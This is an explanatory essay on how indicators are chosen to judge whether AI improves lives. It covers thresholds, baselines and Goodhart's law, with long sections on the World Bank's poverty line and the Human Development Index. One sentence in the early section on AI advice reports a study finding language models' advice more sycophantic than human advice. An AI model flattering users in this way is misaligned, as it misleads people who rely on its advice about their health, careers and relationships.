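# Choosing indicators to judge whether AI deployment is making lives better

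## The choices behind any indicator of better lives

An indicator is a number that people take as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. For example, statisticians cannot directly measure the health of a population, so they estimate life expectancy and treat it as a sign of health. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines an indicator as a stand-in for things "that are not directly measurable", and notes that people often use the word loosely for any statistic about social conditions. This loose usage makes it easy to forget that somebody had to judge what the number represents.

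More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them ask it for advice on their health, careers and relationships as well as for help at work. At that scale, we need indicators to judge whether it makes their lives better. Building an indicator means choosing what to measure, where to put any threshold (a cut-off that sorts people into two groups), how to combine numbers, and what baseline to compare the result with. Someone must also have the authority to make these choices. Two careful teams can study the same people, make one of these choices differently, and reach opposite conclusions.

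### What to measure

Usage measures record how much people use AI and for what. Behaviour measures record how the AI acts, such as how often a chatbot flatters a user who is in the wrong. Outcome measures record what happens to people's lives, such as their earnings, their illnesses or their satisfaction with life. Usage is easy to measure because the software logs it, but measuring outcomes takes more work because someone has to find the users again months later.

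More AI usage does not necessarily mean better outcomes. A person who loses a job and asks a chatbot to rewrite an application forty times adds forty requests to the total. A student who replaces a good textbook with an equally good AI tutor also adds to usage, but learns no more than the textbook would have taught. Employees whose manager orders them to use an assistant count as users whether or not it helps them. Usage data can also miss people who are affected by AI but may never use it themselves, such as an illustrator whose client now generates the pictures.

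Research on whether people follow AI advice comes closer to measuring outcomes than a count of conversations does, but it doesn't show whether their lives improved, because people can follow bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect people over time, summarises earlier work on AI advice. In a 2025 study it describes, by Luettgau and colleagues, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Cheng and colleagues, covered in the same summary, found language models' advice more sycophantic than advice from human volunteers online, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. However, in an experiment by Landes and colleagues, few people adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

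Even a measure of outcomes may not capture what it is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which it does. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea for qualities that no single measure fully defines. In the paper's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. This correlation alone doesn't show that the test measures anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The psychologist therefore works out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety. Scores should track friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and they should have little to do with social class or career aims. If both predictions hold, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

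Cronbach and Meehl also used the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because its readings roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It then proved so much more consistent than touch that it became the standard for checking touch. No comparable instrument exists for measuring a good life, so the case for treating survey answers as a sign of one rests on more modest evidence, such as whether answers fall when people lose their jobs and whether they stay much the same regardless of who is asking.

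Construct validity is harder to establish with AI because AI can change the task being measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. The measure may cover only the part of performance that AI makes easier, or scores may rise because of something irrelevant, such as fluent or long-winded text. To find out whether someone who produced a better essay with AI has become a better writer, researchers would need to see them write another essay without it.

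### What researchers have measured so far

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) is the largest review of this research. It covers 1,291 studies, 768 of which deal with well-being. Most of those 768 are about social cohesion (which includes misinformation, surveillance and concentrated power), inequality and employment, followed by health and income. Hardly any look at cognitive abilities or subjective well-being, meaning how satisfied people say they are with life and how they say they feel. This is surprising, because how people think and feel is a large part of what most people mean by a better life.

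About 54% of the studies are conceptual, 18% are qualitative and only 28% are quantitative. The conceptual share is higher in health, at 66%, although one might expect trials and patient records there.

Overall, 44% of the well-being studies portray AI's effects as positive and 46% as negative, but this balance depends on which topics researchers studied. Studies of income and health lean positive (55% and 51%), while studies of inequality and social cohesion lean negative (57% and 51%). If researchers had written more papers on health and fewer on inequality, the overall balance would have been positive, even if nobody's life had changed. The percentages also count papers, which the reviewers graded by the balance of effects each one reported. A paper that argues from theory counts as much as one with data.

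The few studies of subjective well-being are mixed but lean slightly positive, 46% to 41%, probably because many of them test tools built to make people feel better. By contrast, Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite what they describe as the first empirical study of the question, by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, which covered 137 countries and found lower current and expected well-being where AI adoption was higher. Countries that adopt AI quickly differ in many other ways, so this association can't show what effect AI itself had. The review's main searches stopped at the end of 2024, so most of its evidence concerns much weaker systems than people use today.

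### One group of users, three headlines

An indicator's result can depend heavily on the threshold, the baseline and the method of combining individual scores, as this invented example shows. A thousand people each rate their satisfaction with life at 6.0 out of 10, and all of them start using an AI adviser. A year later, 950 of them rate it at 6.3 and the other 50 at 4.3. The gains total 285 points and the losses 85, so the average has risen by 0.2 to 6.2.

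The share of people below a threshold is called the headcount ratio. With a threshold of 5, it has risen from 0% to 5%. The result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At 4, the share is 0% both before and after, while at 6.2 it falls from 100% to 5%, which looks like a large improvement. The international poverty line is a threshold of this type, applied to incomes.

Averaging the thousand answers is also a choice, because it lets one person's gain cancel another's equal loss. Someone who thinks losses matter more can give them more weight, and if a lost point counts more than about 3.4 times as much as a gained one, the year counts as a bad one. Weighing is harder when the numbers describe different parts of life. A composite index such as the Human Development Index combines them into one score using chosen weights, while a dashboard shows them side by side and leaves the weighing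 to the reader.

So far every comparison has been with the starting point. But suppose that similar people without the adviser also rose by 0.2 on average over the same year, perhaps because the economy picked up. Then the adviser's average effect is zero. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the thing being judged. Nobody can observe it, because the same people can't live through the same year both with and without the adviser, so a comparison group stands in for it. The best comparison group comes from assigning the adviser at random, since people who choose it may already be more hopeful, or lonelier, than those who don't.

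| Choice | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Average, against the starting point | 6.0 to 6.2 | Life satisfaction rises among users of AI adviser |
| Share below 5, against the starting point | 0% to 5% | One in twenty users of AI adviser now dissatisfied with life |
| Average, against similar non-users | Both up 0.2 | AI adviser makes no average difference to life satisfaction |

All three headlines are accurate. The third best answers what the adviser did, but it is incomplete. If everyone in the comparison group rose by exactly 0.2 points, the adviser raised the scores of 950 people by an extra 0.1 and lowered those of 50 people by 1.9, so the total gain and total loss cancel at 95 points each. If instead the comparison group split just as the users did, with 5% of them falling to 4.3, there is no sign that the adviser hurt or helped anyone. The two cases have the same averages but can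 be distinguished by the share of the comparison group below 5, which is 0% in the first and 5% in the second.

### Who decides

The firm that sells the adviser would probably prefer the first headline, and a mental health charity the second. Both headlines would be true, so it matters who picks the measure. The preface to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *People Progress Participation* quotes a 1998 argument for choosing measures of progress with the whole community, because indicators frame debates and affect budgets. There is also a practical reason. *Indicators of Societal Progress* compared five sets of progress indicators, from the European Union's to one for Santa Cruz, California, and concluded that decision-makers will use indicators only if they see them as legitimate, among other conditions.

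Measuring something also affects the people left out. *Position* (2025), a paper that treats evaluating generative AI as a social science problem, gives the example of a team that wants to know whether a system demeans particular social groups. The team has to list the groups, and any group it omits drops in priority, which can reinforce existing inequalities. Members of a listed group may also feel excluded if the team consults them only after fixing the definitions. Few of the well-being studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed used methods that involve the people affected.

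Wider consultation has its own cost, since a measure that everyone accepts can still have poor construct validity.

### When people aim at the number

Any of these choices may work well until something depends on the result. In *Whither Now?* (1997), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls estimating, at the Bank of England in 1970, how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years it had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, in large part because banks had begun to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest rates. It stayed stable for a narrower measure. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen.

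Goodhart's law holds that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Goodhart wrote it as a joking footnote in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, and republished the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart added that the authorities are tempted too, because they want to show success against the target they set and may ignore manipulation they suspect.

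Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, worked out how manipulation depends on the scoring formula. Suppose a lender publishes a formula that gives weight β to a number describing each applicant, and that shifting this number by *a* costs the applicant (c/2)*a*², where a higher c makes shifting more expensive. The applicant's best move is to shift it by β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the inflation. In practice c is hard to know, but a lender who knew it could subtract the expected inflation and recover accurate predictions. Applicants would still spend effort on manipulation that gained them nothing.

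The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Relying on an indicator can therefore damage the process being measured as well as the statistic. For example, some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These deals raised the clearance rate while making the justice system work less well.

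Campbell's other main example was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors earned more when pupils' test scores rose and taught the children the answers to the test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence rather than the scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that developers can likewise optimise an AI model for speed and similar measures without any gain in human skill.

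An outside evaluator exposed the Texarkana contractors, and Campbell wanted every system of indicators to have permanent outside evaluators. He also assumed that using several imperfect indicators at once would reduce the pressure on each, but V. Ridgeway, who had studied performance measures in the 1950s, doubted this.

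## The international poverty line: how a threshold changes the story

The World Bank has used the international poverty line since 1990 to count the people who live in extreme poverty. The United Nations uses that count to track progress toward its first Sustainable Development Goal, which is to end extreme poverty by 2030, and campaigners and columnists use it to argue about whether the world is getting better. The World Bank (2026) estimates that in 2024 about 824 million people, 10.1% of humanity, lived below the line, which is $3 a day.

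These are international dollars. A dollar's worth of local currency buys more in Burkina Faso than a dollar buys in the United States, so the World Bank converts each currency at a rate that makes one international dollar buy, in every country, what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Even so, the line is very low. Three World Bank economists calculate in *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (August 2026) that a family of six falls below it if everything they consume in a month is worth less than about $675 in 2026 prices.

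### How the World Bank sets the line

To count the poor, the World Bank needs a poverty line and an estimate of how many people live at each level of income. The estimate comes from household surveys, which ask people what they earn or, in most poorer countries, what they consume. The Bank converts the answers into international dollars using purchasing power parities (PPPs), conversion rates based on the prices of similar goods in different countries. Countries run their surveys in different years, so the Bank adjusts each one to a common year using the growth of the national economy. This assumes that everyone's income in a country has grown at the same rate since the last survey, so the count does not show whether the poorest have fallen behind.

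The international poverty line is based on the poverty lines that governments set. Most countries set their own, in their own currencies and often with different amounts for different regions or household sizes, so nobody can compare them directly. Our World in Data's explainer *$3 a day* (2025) describes how the World Bank gets round this by working backwards from each country's official poverty rate. Ethiopia's official rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the World Bank's data for that year, 23.5% of Ethiopians lived on $2.59 a day or less in 2021 prices, so $2.59 becomes Ethiopia's comparable line.

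The World Bank now holds 1,747 of these harmonised lines from 163 countries. For each country, it picks the line closest in time to 2021, then keeps the 23 countries that had low-income status when they set their line. It then takes the median, or middle value, of those 23 lines. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), this was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which rounds to $3.00 to the nearest ten cents.

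The 23 lines run from about $1.50 to $5. According to Our World in Data, Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues found that some cluster around $2.00 and others around $3.40 in the working paper behind the new line, *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (2025). A median that sits between two clusters can change a lot when a few countries' lines move from one cluster to the other. However, Foster and colleagues got similar values when they combined the lines in other ways.

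The method behind the international poverty line dates from 1990, when researchers converted the national poverty lines of some of the poorest countries into a common currency and found that six of those lines came to about $1 a day. A World Bank report that year, quoted in Brookings' *Why the World Bank is taking a wide angle view of poverty*, called any global line "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

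### The June 2025 revision

In June 2025 the World Bank replaced its international poverty line of $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices, with one of $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices. Its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. The additional 125 million people had not become poorer, and the same update raised the estimated incomes of the world's poorest people.

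According to Our World in Data, the poorest tenth of humanity in 2024 lived on up to $2.34 a day in the old data and up to $3.00 in the new data. US inflation of about 11% between 2017 and 2021 accounts for part of the difference, leaving a real increase of about 16%. Part of that increase comes from a better survey in India, where interviewers used to ask what people had consumed over the past 30 days. They now ask about the past week for perishable food and the past year for a few rare purchases, and people remember more. New price data also showed that living costs in low-income countries were lower than statisticians had thought.

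Higher incomes would have meant a lower count if the line had only kept pace with inflation, which would have taken it to $2.38.

| Data and line | People in extreme poverty in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old data, $2.15 in 2017 prices | 692 million |
| New data, $2.38 in 2021 prices (same purchasing power as the old line) | about 540 million |
| New data, $3.00 in 2021 prices | 817 million |

The better income data alone would therefore have cut the count by about a fifth, but with the higher line as well, the count rose by 18%.

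Most of the rise in the line came from several low-income countries, many of them in West Africa, that had raised their own lines. Burkina Faso's went from $2.16 in 2017 prices to $3.04 in 2021 prices, and Mali's from $1.95 to $3.41. These countries had adopted more detailed surveys, which recorded more consumption, especially of things other than food. Poor countries usually set their poverty line at the cost of a basic food basket plus an allowance for other needs. They base the allowance on what households consume, so the line goes up when a survey records more of that consumption. The World Bank therefore argues that the new line reflects better measurement of the cost of basic needs rather than higher ambitions.

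This defence works well for Burkina Faso, where measured consumption and the poverty line rose together, but less well for a low-income country that kept its old survey, because the line rose without a matching rise in recorded consumption.

The disagreement is about what the line should hold constant. A line with constant purchasing power shows whether people can buy more than they used to, and by that measure the June 2025 figures were good news. A line based on the poorest countries' current definitions of poverty has to move when they revise those definitions, so a rise in the count no longer means that anyone has become poorer. World Bank staff wrote of the update that the world is "poorer than we thought". Our World in Data wrote that it did not mean the world was poorer, which is the better description because the poorest people turned out to be consuming more.

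The World Bank also publishes two higher lines, typical of lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, and the same update moved the number of people below them in opposite directions. At the lower-middle-income line, which went from $3.65 to $4.20, the number of poor people in 2022 fell by 180 million, mostly because of the Indian survey. At the upper-middle-income line, which went from $6.85 to $8.30, the number rose by 258 million.

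The revision also made past progress look better. It raised the extreme poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990 but by only 1.5 points for 2022, so the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian Cato Institute, covered the release under the headline *Global extreme poverty rate fell from 2022 to 2025*.

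The size of a change to the poverty line in dollars is a poor guide to its effect on the number of people counted as poor. The World Bank's *Principles and Practice in Measuring Global Poverty* (2016) describes how the line rose from $1.25 to $1.90 in 2015 while the global count stayed largely unchanged, because the rise mainly reflected new estimates of what a dollar buys in poor countries. That rise was proportionally larger than the one in 2025.

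The economist Michailis Moatsos thinks the World Bank should not have changed the international poverty line. In The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025), he points out that a commission under the economist Tony Atkinson advised the Bank to leave the line alone until 2030, and that the Bank has since changed it twice. He also compares the Bank's estimates of extreme poverty in India in 2011, which were 22.8% with 2011 price data, 16.2% with 2017 price data and 27.1% with 2021 price data. These differences don't reflect any change in how Indians lived that year. Following the commission's advice would have made the count easier to interpret up to the 2030 deadline, but the line would have gradually drifted away from what poor countries mean by poverty.

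### The 2019 dispute

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, showing a steep fall in the share of people in extreme poverty since 1820. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the chart in the *Guardian*. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had used the same data to argue that life is improving, replied in a letter published in *Is the world really getting poorer* (2019), a post on the biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True. Hickel answered at length in *A letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*.

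Hickel argued that data from before 1981 are too sketchy to support the long-run chart, and that the poverty line of the time, $1.90 a day, was too low to mean anything. By that line, about 700 million people were poor, while the UN's food agency estimated that 815 million did not get enough calories for even minimal activity. Hickel asked how there could be fewer poor people than hungry ones. This is an argument about construct validity, because a good measure of poverty ought to include people who cannot afford enough to eat. Hickel preferred a line of about $7.40 a day, which the researcher Peter Edwards had estimated that people need for a normal life expectancy. Hickel also cited estimates ranging from about $5 for basic nutrition to $15 for a line in keeping with the US one.

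At a poverty line of $7.40 a day, the share of the world's people in poverty fell only from 71% in 1981 to 58% in 2013, while the number in poverty rose from 3.2 billion to 4.2 billion. Hickel argued that the number matters at least as much as the share. In the Rome Declaration of 1996, governments promised to reduce the number of people in poverty. Their later goals used the share instead, which made progress look faster.

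Pinker answered that the whole distribution of income had shifted upwards, so "the trend is the same wherever you set it". Roser and Joe Hasell, a colleague at Our World in Data, replied that the share of people in poverty had fallen at every line. The economist Charles Kenny had made this case two years earlier in *Really, Global Poverty Is Falling. Honest* (Center for Global Development, 2017). Between 1990 and 2013, the share of people in developing countries living below $1.90 a day fell from 35% to 11%, the share below $7.40 from 87% to 68%, and the share below $10 from 92% to 77%.

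These figures support Pinker on the direction of the trend, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which poverty line is used. The share of people below the line fell by about two thirds at $1.90 and by only about a fifth at $7.40. The direction also depends on which countries are counted. According to Hickel, the share of people outside China living below $7.40 rose from 62% to 68% between 1980 and 2000.

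The number of poor people can rise while lives improve. Kenny calculated that the number below $7.40 had grown from 3.8 billion to 4.1 billion since 1990, and argued that it grew mainly because fewer people were dying, not because people were earning less. A child who survives in a poor family adds one to the count. Hickel's own figures imply that the number of people above $7.40 more than doubled, from about 1.3 billion to 3 billion, while the number below it rose by a third. Had the share below the line stayed at 71%, about 5.1 billion people would have been poor in 2013 instead of 4.2 billion.

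Shares have the opposite flaw, because early deaths among the poor can lower them. The economist Branko Milanovic similarly noted in *Global poverty over the long-term* (2019) that when people die as forced labourers or in a famine, average income among the survivors goes up. A government planning food aid also needs to know how many people to feed, whatever their share of the population.

Milanovic's post praised Roser's work as indispensable but criticised Pinker and Gates for promoting it too stridently and ignoring its caveats, several of which Hickel had rightly raised. Most of these caveats concern the older part of the chart. Estimates for the nineteenth century rely on national output, which overstates growth when people start paying for things they used to do or gather for themselves. A villager who loses the use of common land and takes a job in a mine may look richer in the statistics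 while having less to eat. The income distributions for that period are also fragile; for example, a single one is used for 37 African countries. Milanovic added that economists seriously debate both the price level that poor people face and the choice of $1.90.

These caveats matter much less for the recent decline, because household surveys cover the years since 1981. The World Bank now publishes estimates back to 1950. Its *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* (October 2026) estimates that about 60% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 1950, compared with 10% in 2025.

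The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Hickel and Kenny had already written a list of shared positions, the Center for Global Development's *12 Things We Can Agree On about Global Poverty* (2018). It begins by accepting that there is no single simple story of progress and that the share and the number of people in poverty are both important. The columnist Noah Smith pointed out, in Noahpinion's *Against Hickelism*, that poverty had fallen whether the line was set at $1.90 or $5.50 a day. Hickel, in *A response to Noah Smith about global poverty*, accepted that the incomes of poor people had risen since 1981 and that their average distance below the line had shrunk. He objected that their daily incomes had grown by only about two cents a year, far too little to lift them out of poverty.

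Pinker and Hickel still disagreed about what counts as enough progress. Pinker compared present poverty with past poverty, which makes the fall look like a historic success. Hickel compared it with what the world could afford. On his figures, only about 5% of new income from global growth goes to the poorest 60% of humanity, so the capacity to end poverty has grown much faster than poverty has fallen. Choosing a different poverty line can't settle this, because they disagree about which baseline to use.

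The other remaining dispute was about cause. Hickel accused Pinker of crediting free-market capitalism with the decline, and replied that most of it took place in East Asia, where governments opened their economies gradually and kept industrial policy and trade protection. Countries that cut tariffs, subsidies and social spending under International Monetary Fund and World Bank programmes in the 1980s and 1990s did much worse. Hickel is right that a fall in poverty doesn't show what caused it, but his comparison doesn't establish his own explanation either. China opened its markets and steered its industries at the same time, and countries that accepted the programmes were often already in a crisis. Working out which policy reduced poverty requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which poverty statistics don't provide.

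### The case against low lines

A headcount doesn't measure what happens to people above the line. If a family's income rises from $3.10 to $4 a day per person, the count at $3 doesn't change. The economists Lant Pritchett and Martina Viarengo think this makes a low line a bad guide to progress. Their *Raising the Bar* (2026) gives the example of an Indonesian household at the 3rd percentile, poorer than 97% of the country but just above the extreme poverty line. Neither a gain in its income nor a gain for the median Danish household, which consumes 30 times more, reduces measured extreme poverty. In early 2025, fewer than 2% of Indonesians and 5% of Pakistanis were below the line, so either government could help poor people a great deal without changing the headcount much.

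Pritchett and Viarengo would keep the low line and add a much higher one, at $21.50 a day in 2017 prices. They estimated this upper line in two ways. First, they looked for the level of consumption at which households typically achieve a decent standard of living, using indicators such as the share of their budget spent on food. Second, they looked for the level at which an extra dollar adds so little to well-being that ignoring it does little harm, which often gave an even higher figure. They acknowledge that $21.50 is also convenient because it is ten times the old $2.15 line.

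Our World in Data calculates that a poverty line of roughly $30 a day, the level of Britain's own line, would classify about 80% of the world's people as poor. World Bank staff object that such a line would draw attention away from the people who need it most. In *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, they calculate that the countries with the largest share of people just below $30 include Slovakia and Hungary, so a small rise in incomes there would reduce the poverty headcount the most. Meanwhile, the incomes of the poorest tenth of humanity have grown only 0.1% a year over the past decade. The World Bank staff agree that any exact line is partly arbitrary, and they defend having a very low line without insisting that it be $3 a day.

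The objection is strong against a simple headcount at $30, but Pritchett and Viarengo want to pair the high line with measures that give more weight to people further below it. One standard measure squares each person's shortfall. With a line of $21.50, someone on $2 a day is $19.50 short and someone on $15 is $6.50 short. An extra dollar for the person on $2 then reduces the total by about three times as much as an extra dollar for the person on $15. This gives priority to the poorest while still counting gains for everyone else below the line. However, a squared shortfall is much harder to explain to voters than a number of people.

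### Depth below the line

A headcount also doesn't measure how far below the line people are. The simplest remedy is the poverty gap index, which is the average shortfall across the whole population, expressed as a fraction of the line. People above the line count as having zero shortfall.

Suppose the five people in a village live on $1.50, $2.90, $2.90, $6 and $20 a day. A year later the two on $2.90 have moved up to $3.10, and the poorest has dropped to $1. With a poverty line of $3 a day, the shortfalls in the first year are $1.50, $0.10 and $0.10, which add up to $1.70. Dividing by five people and by the $3 line gives 11.3%. In the second year only one person is below the line, but that person is $2 short, which gives 13.3%.

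| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio at $3 | 60% | 20% |
| Poverty gap index at $3 | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Headcount ratio at $7.40 | 80% | 80% |

Poverty among the same five villagers has fallen by two thirds, worsened or stayed the same, depending on how it is measured. The village's total income has fallen by ten cents.

The example also shows how a government could game a headcount. Lifting both people on $2.90 to the line costs 20 cents a day, while lifting the poorest costs $1.50. An official with a target to meet would get the quickest results by helping the people who need the least help. The poverty gap index removes this incentive because ten cents counts the same wherever it goes below the line.

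Measures of depth also have problems. In November 2026 the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reported that average consumption worldwide had risen by about 70% since 1990, from $13 to $22 a day, while among the extremely poor it had risen by only 10%, from $1.80 to $1.95. Part of this gap is built into the measure, because anyone who passes $3 a day leaves the group. A 70% rise from $1.80 would give $3.06, which is above the line. The figure of 0.1% a year for the poorest tenth is stronger evidence that the poorest are being left behind, because that group always contains the same share of humanity.

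### Showing every threshold

A statistician can plot the headcount ratio at every possible poverty line instead of defending one. The horizontal axis shows the threshold, the vertical axis shows the share of people below it, and each year has its own curve.

For the village, the second-year curve is higher between $1 and $1.50 because one person has fallen into that range. It is lower between $2.90 and $3.10, where the headcount drops from 60% to 20%, so the apparent success at $3 holds only within that 20-cent band. Everywhere else the two curves coincide. Because the curves cross, whether poverty appears to have risen or fallen depends on which line a report uses.

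If the later year's curve is never above the earlier year's, the headcount has not risen at any poverty line, and neither has the poverty gap index. The choice of line then affects only how large the improvement looks. Pinker claimed this about the world as a whole, and Kenny's figures are consistent with it.

The curve also shows the depth of poverty. The area under it from zero to a given line equals the average shortfall below that line in dollars. For the village, this is 34 cents in the first year and 40 cents in the second. Dividing by $3 gives the earlier figures of 11.3% and 13.3%.

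Pritchett made a similar proposal earlier in *Who is Not Poor*, which recommended reporting poverty at a range of lines instead of dividing everyone into two groups. Our World in Data now plots the share of people below several thresholds since 1990, and the World Bank's online platform lets users choose their own line.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) states that 811 million people live on less than $3 a day in 2026, and that the rate has not changed since 2019. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news report on the same publication, notes that poverty measured at $4.20 and $8.30 a day has kept falling at its earlier pace. Using only one of these lines would hide either the continued progress at the higher thresholds or the lack of progress among the poorest.

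A curve of shares leaves out the number of people, so it needs a second version multiplied by the population. It also doesn't follow individuals, so if two people swap incomes, the curve stays the same even though one of them is worse off. Errors in the survey or price data carry through to the curve, and may distort it more at some incomes than at others.

Drawing the curve also requires data from below and above the official line. The World Bank publishes enough data for outsiders to test other lines. When an organisation releases only the number of people past its own cut-off, as with OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress, outsiders cannot check whether a slightly different cut-off would have reversed the trend.

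## The Human Development Index: what combining indicators hides

The international poverty line applies to a single quantity, the value of what people consume. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score. This requires a rule for how much of one makes up for a lack of another. UNDP changed that rule in 2010, and critics objected that the new one put almost no value on longer lives in the poorest countries.

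### One number to rival GNP

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister, started the Human Development Report to challenge gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents, as the usual measure of how well a country was doing. In 1989 he asked an old friend, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, to help design an alternative. Sen had long argued that national income leaves out how that income is shared, as well as problems such as disability, disease and a lack of schools. But he did not want to replace one crude number with another. In an interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Finance & Development (2004), Sen recalled telling Haq that a single number would be "very vulgar", and Haq replying that he wanted one "just as vulgar as GNP except it is better".

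Haq thought that a ranking would get attention that a book of tables would not. According to Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005), Sen was persuaded when he saw that newspapers almost everywhere covered the report, although UN reports rarely got any notice. Sen still saw the score as an introduction to the rest of the data, and in Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income* he called it "a kind of appetizer".

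### How UNDP calculates the index

Life expectancy is measured in years and income in dollars, so UNDP first converts each indicator into an index between 0 and 1. It sets a lowest and a highest value, called goalposts, and calculates how far a country has moved from the lowest to the highest. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example.

| Indicator | Benin, 2023 | Goalposts | Index |
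|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 60.8 years | 20 to 85 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 10.4 years | 0 to 18 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults | 3.2 years | 0 to 15 | 0.213 |
| National income per person (2021 prices) | $3,806 | $100 to $75,000 | 0.550 |

The two schooling figures average 0.396, which is Benin's education index. Multiplying the health, education and income indices and taking the cube root gives an HDI of 0.515. UNDP classes an HDI under 0.550 as low human development and 0.800 or above as very high.

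UNDP takes the logarithm of income, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much to the income index as going from $10,000 to $20,000. Income above $75,000 adds nothing, and nine countries had passed that limit by 2023. The lower goalpost for life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below that. The upper goalpost of 85 is less well justified, since people in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino can already expect to live longer.

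### Arithmetic and geometric means

Until 2010 UNDP combined the three indices with an arithmetic mean. Since then it has used a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country that scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income has an arithmetic mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62. A country that scores 0.7 in all three gets 0.70 with either method. Under UNDP's current categories, the uneven country would be in the "high" group with the arithmetic mean and the "medium" group with the geometric mean.

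With an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in any index adds 0.033 to the average, so higher income can offset very poor health at a fixed rate. Economists call this perfect substitution. With a geometric mean, the rate depends on the country's current scores. Raising the uneven country's income index from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.063 to its HDI, while raising its health index from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.022. A zero in any index would make the HDI zero.

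The best reason for switching to a geometric mean is that most people would agree that a country with excellent schools and no functioning hospitals is not doing well on average. However, UNDP still combines the two schooling figures with an arithmetic mean, on the grounds that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into primary and secondary school. If it used a geometric mean there too, Benin's HDI would be about 0.495 instead of 0.515.

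Neither kind of mean can show what a country is good or bad at. For example, Brunei and Kazakhstan have the same score and share 60th place in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

| | Brunei | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 75.3 years | 74.4 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 13.7 years | 14.0 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 9.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Income per person | $75,827 | $30,989 |
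| HDI | 0.837 | 0.837 |

An education minister in Brunei would learn far more from the third row than from the last. If UNDP had kept the arithmetic mean, Brunei would be about 0.01 ahead, because its very high income would make up for more of the schooling its adults lack.

### The implied price of a year of life

Any index that rises with both income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep the score the same if people lived a year less. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (working paper 2010, journal article 2012), Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research department, calculated this price for every country.

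Let *y* be income per person, *m* the lower income goalpost and *L* life expectancy. For small changes, the geometric mean stays the same if one index rises by the same percentage as another falls. Losing a year of life cuts the health index by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20), and gaining a dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(*y* × ln(*y*/*m*)). The gain in income per person that offsets a lost year is therefore *y* × ln(*y*/*m*) / (*L* − 20). If the HDI used the arithmetic mean with today's goalposts, that gain would be about 10% of income per person in every country.

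| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Price with arithmetic mean | Price with geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented poor country | $700 | 58 | $71 (10% of income) | $36 (5%) |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 (10%) | $339 (9%) |
| Invented rich country | $70,000 | 82 | $7,130 (10%) | $7,400 (11%) |

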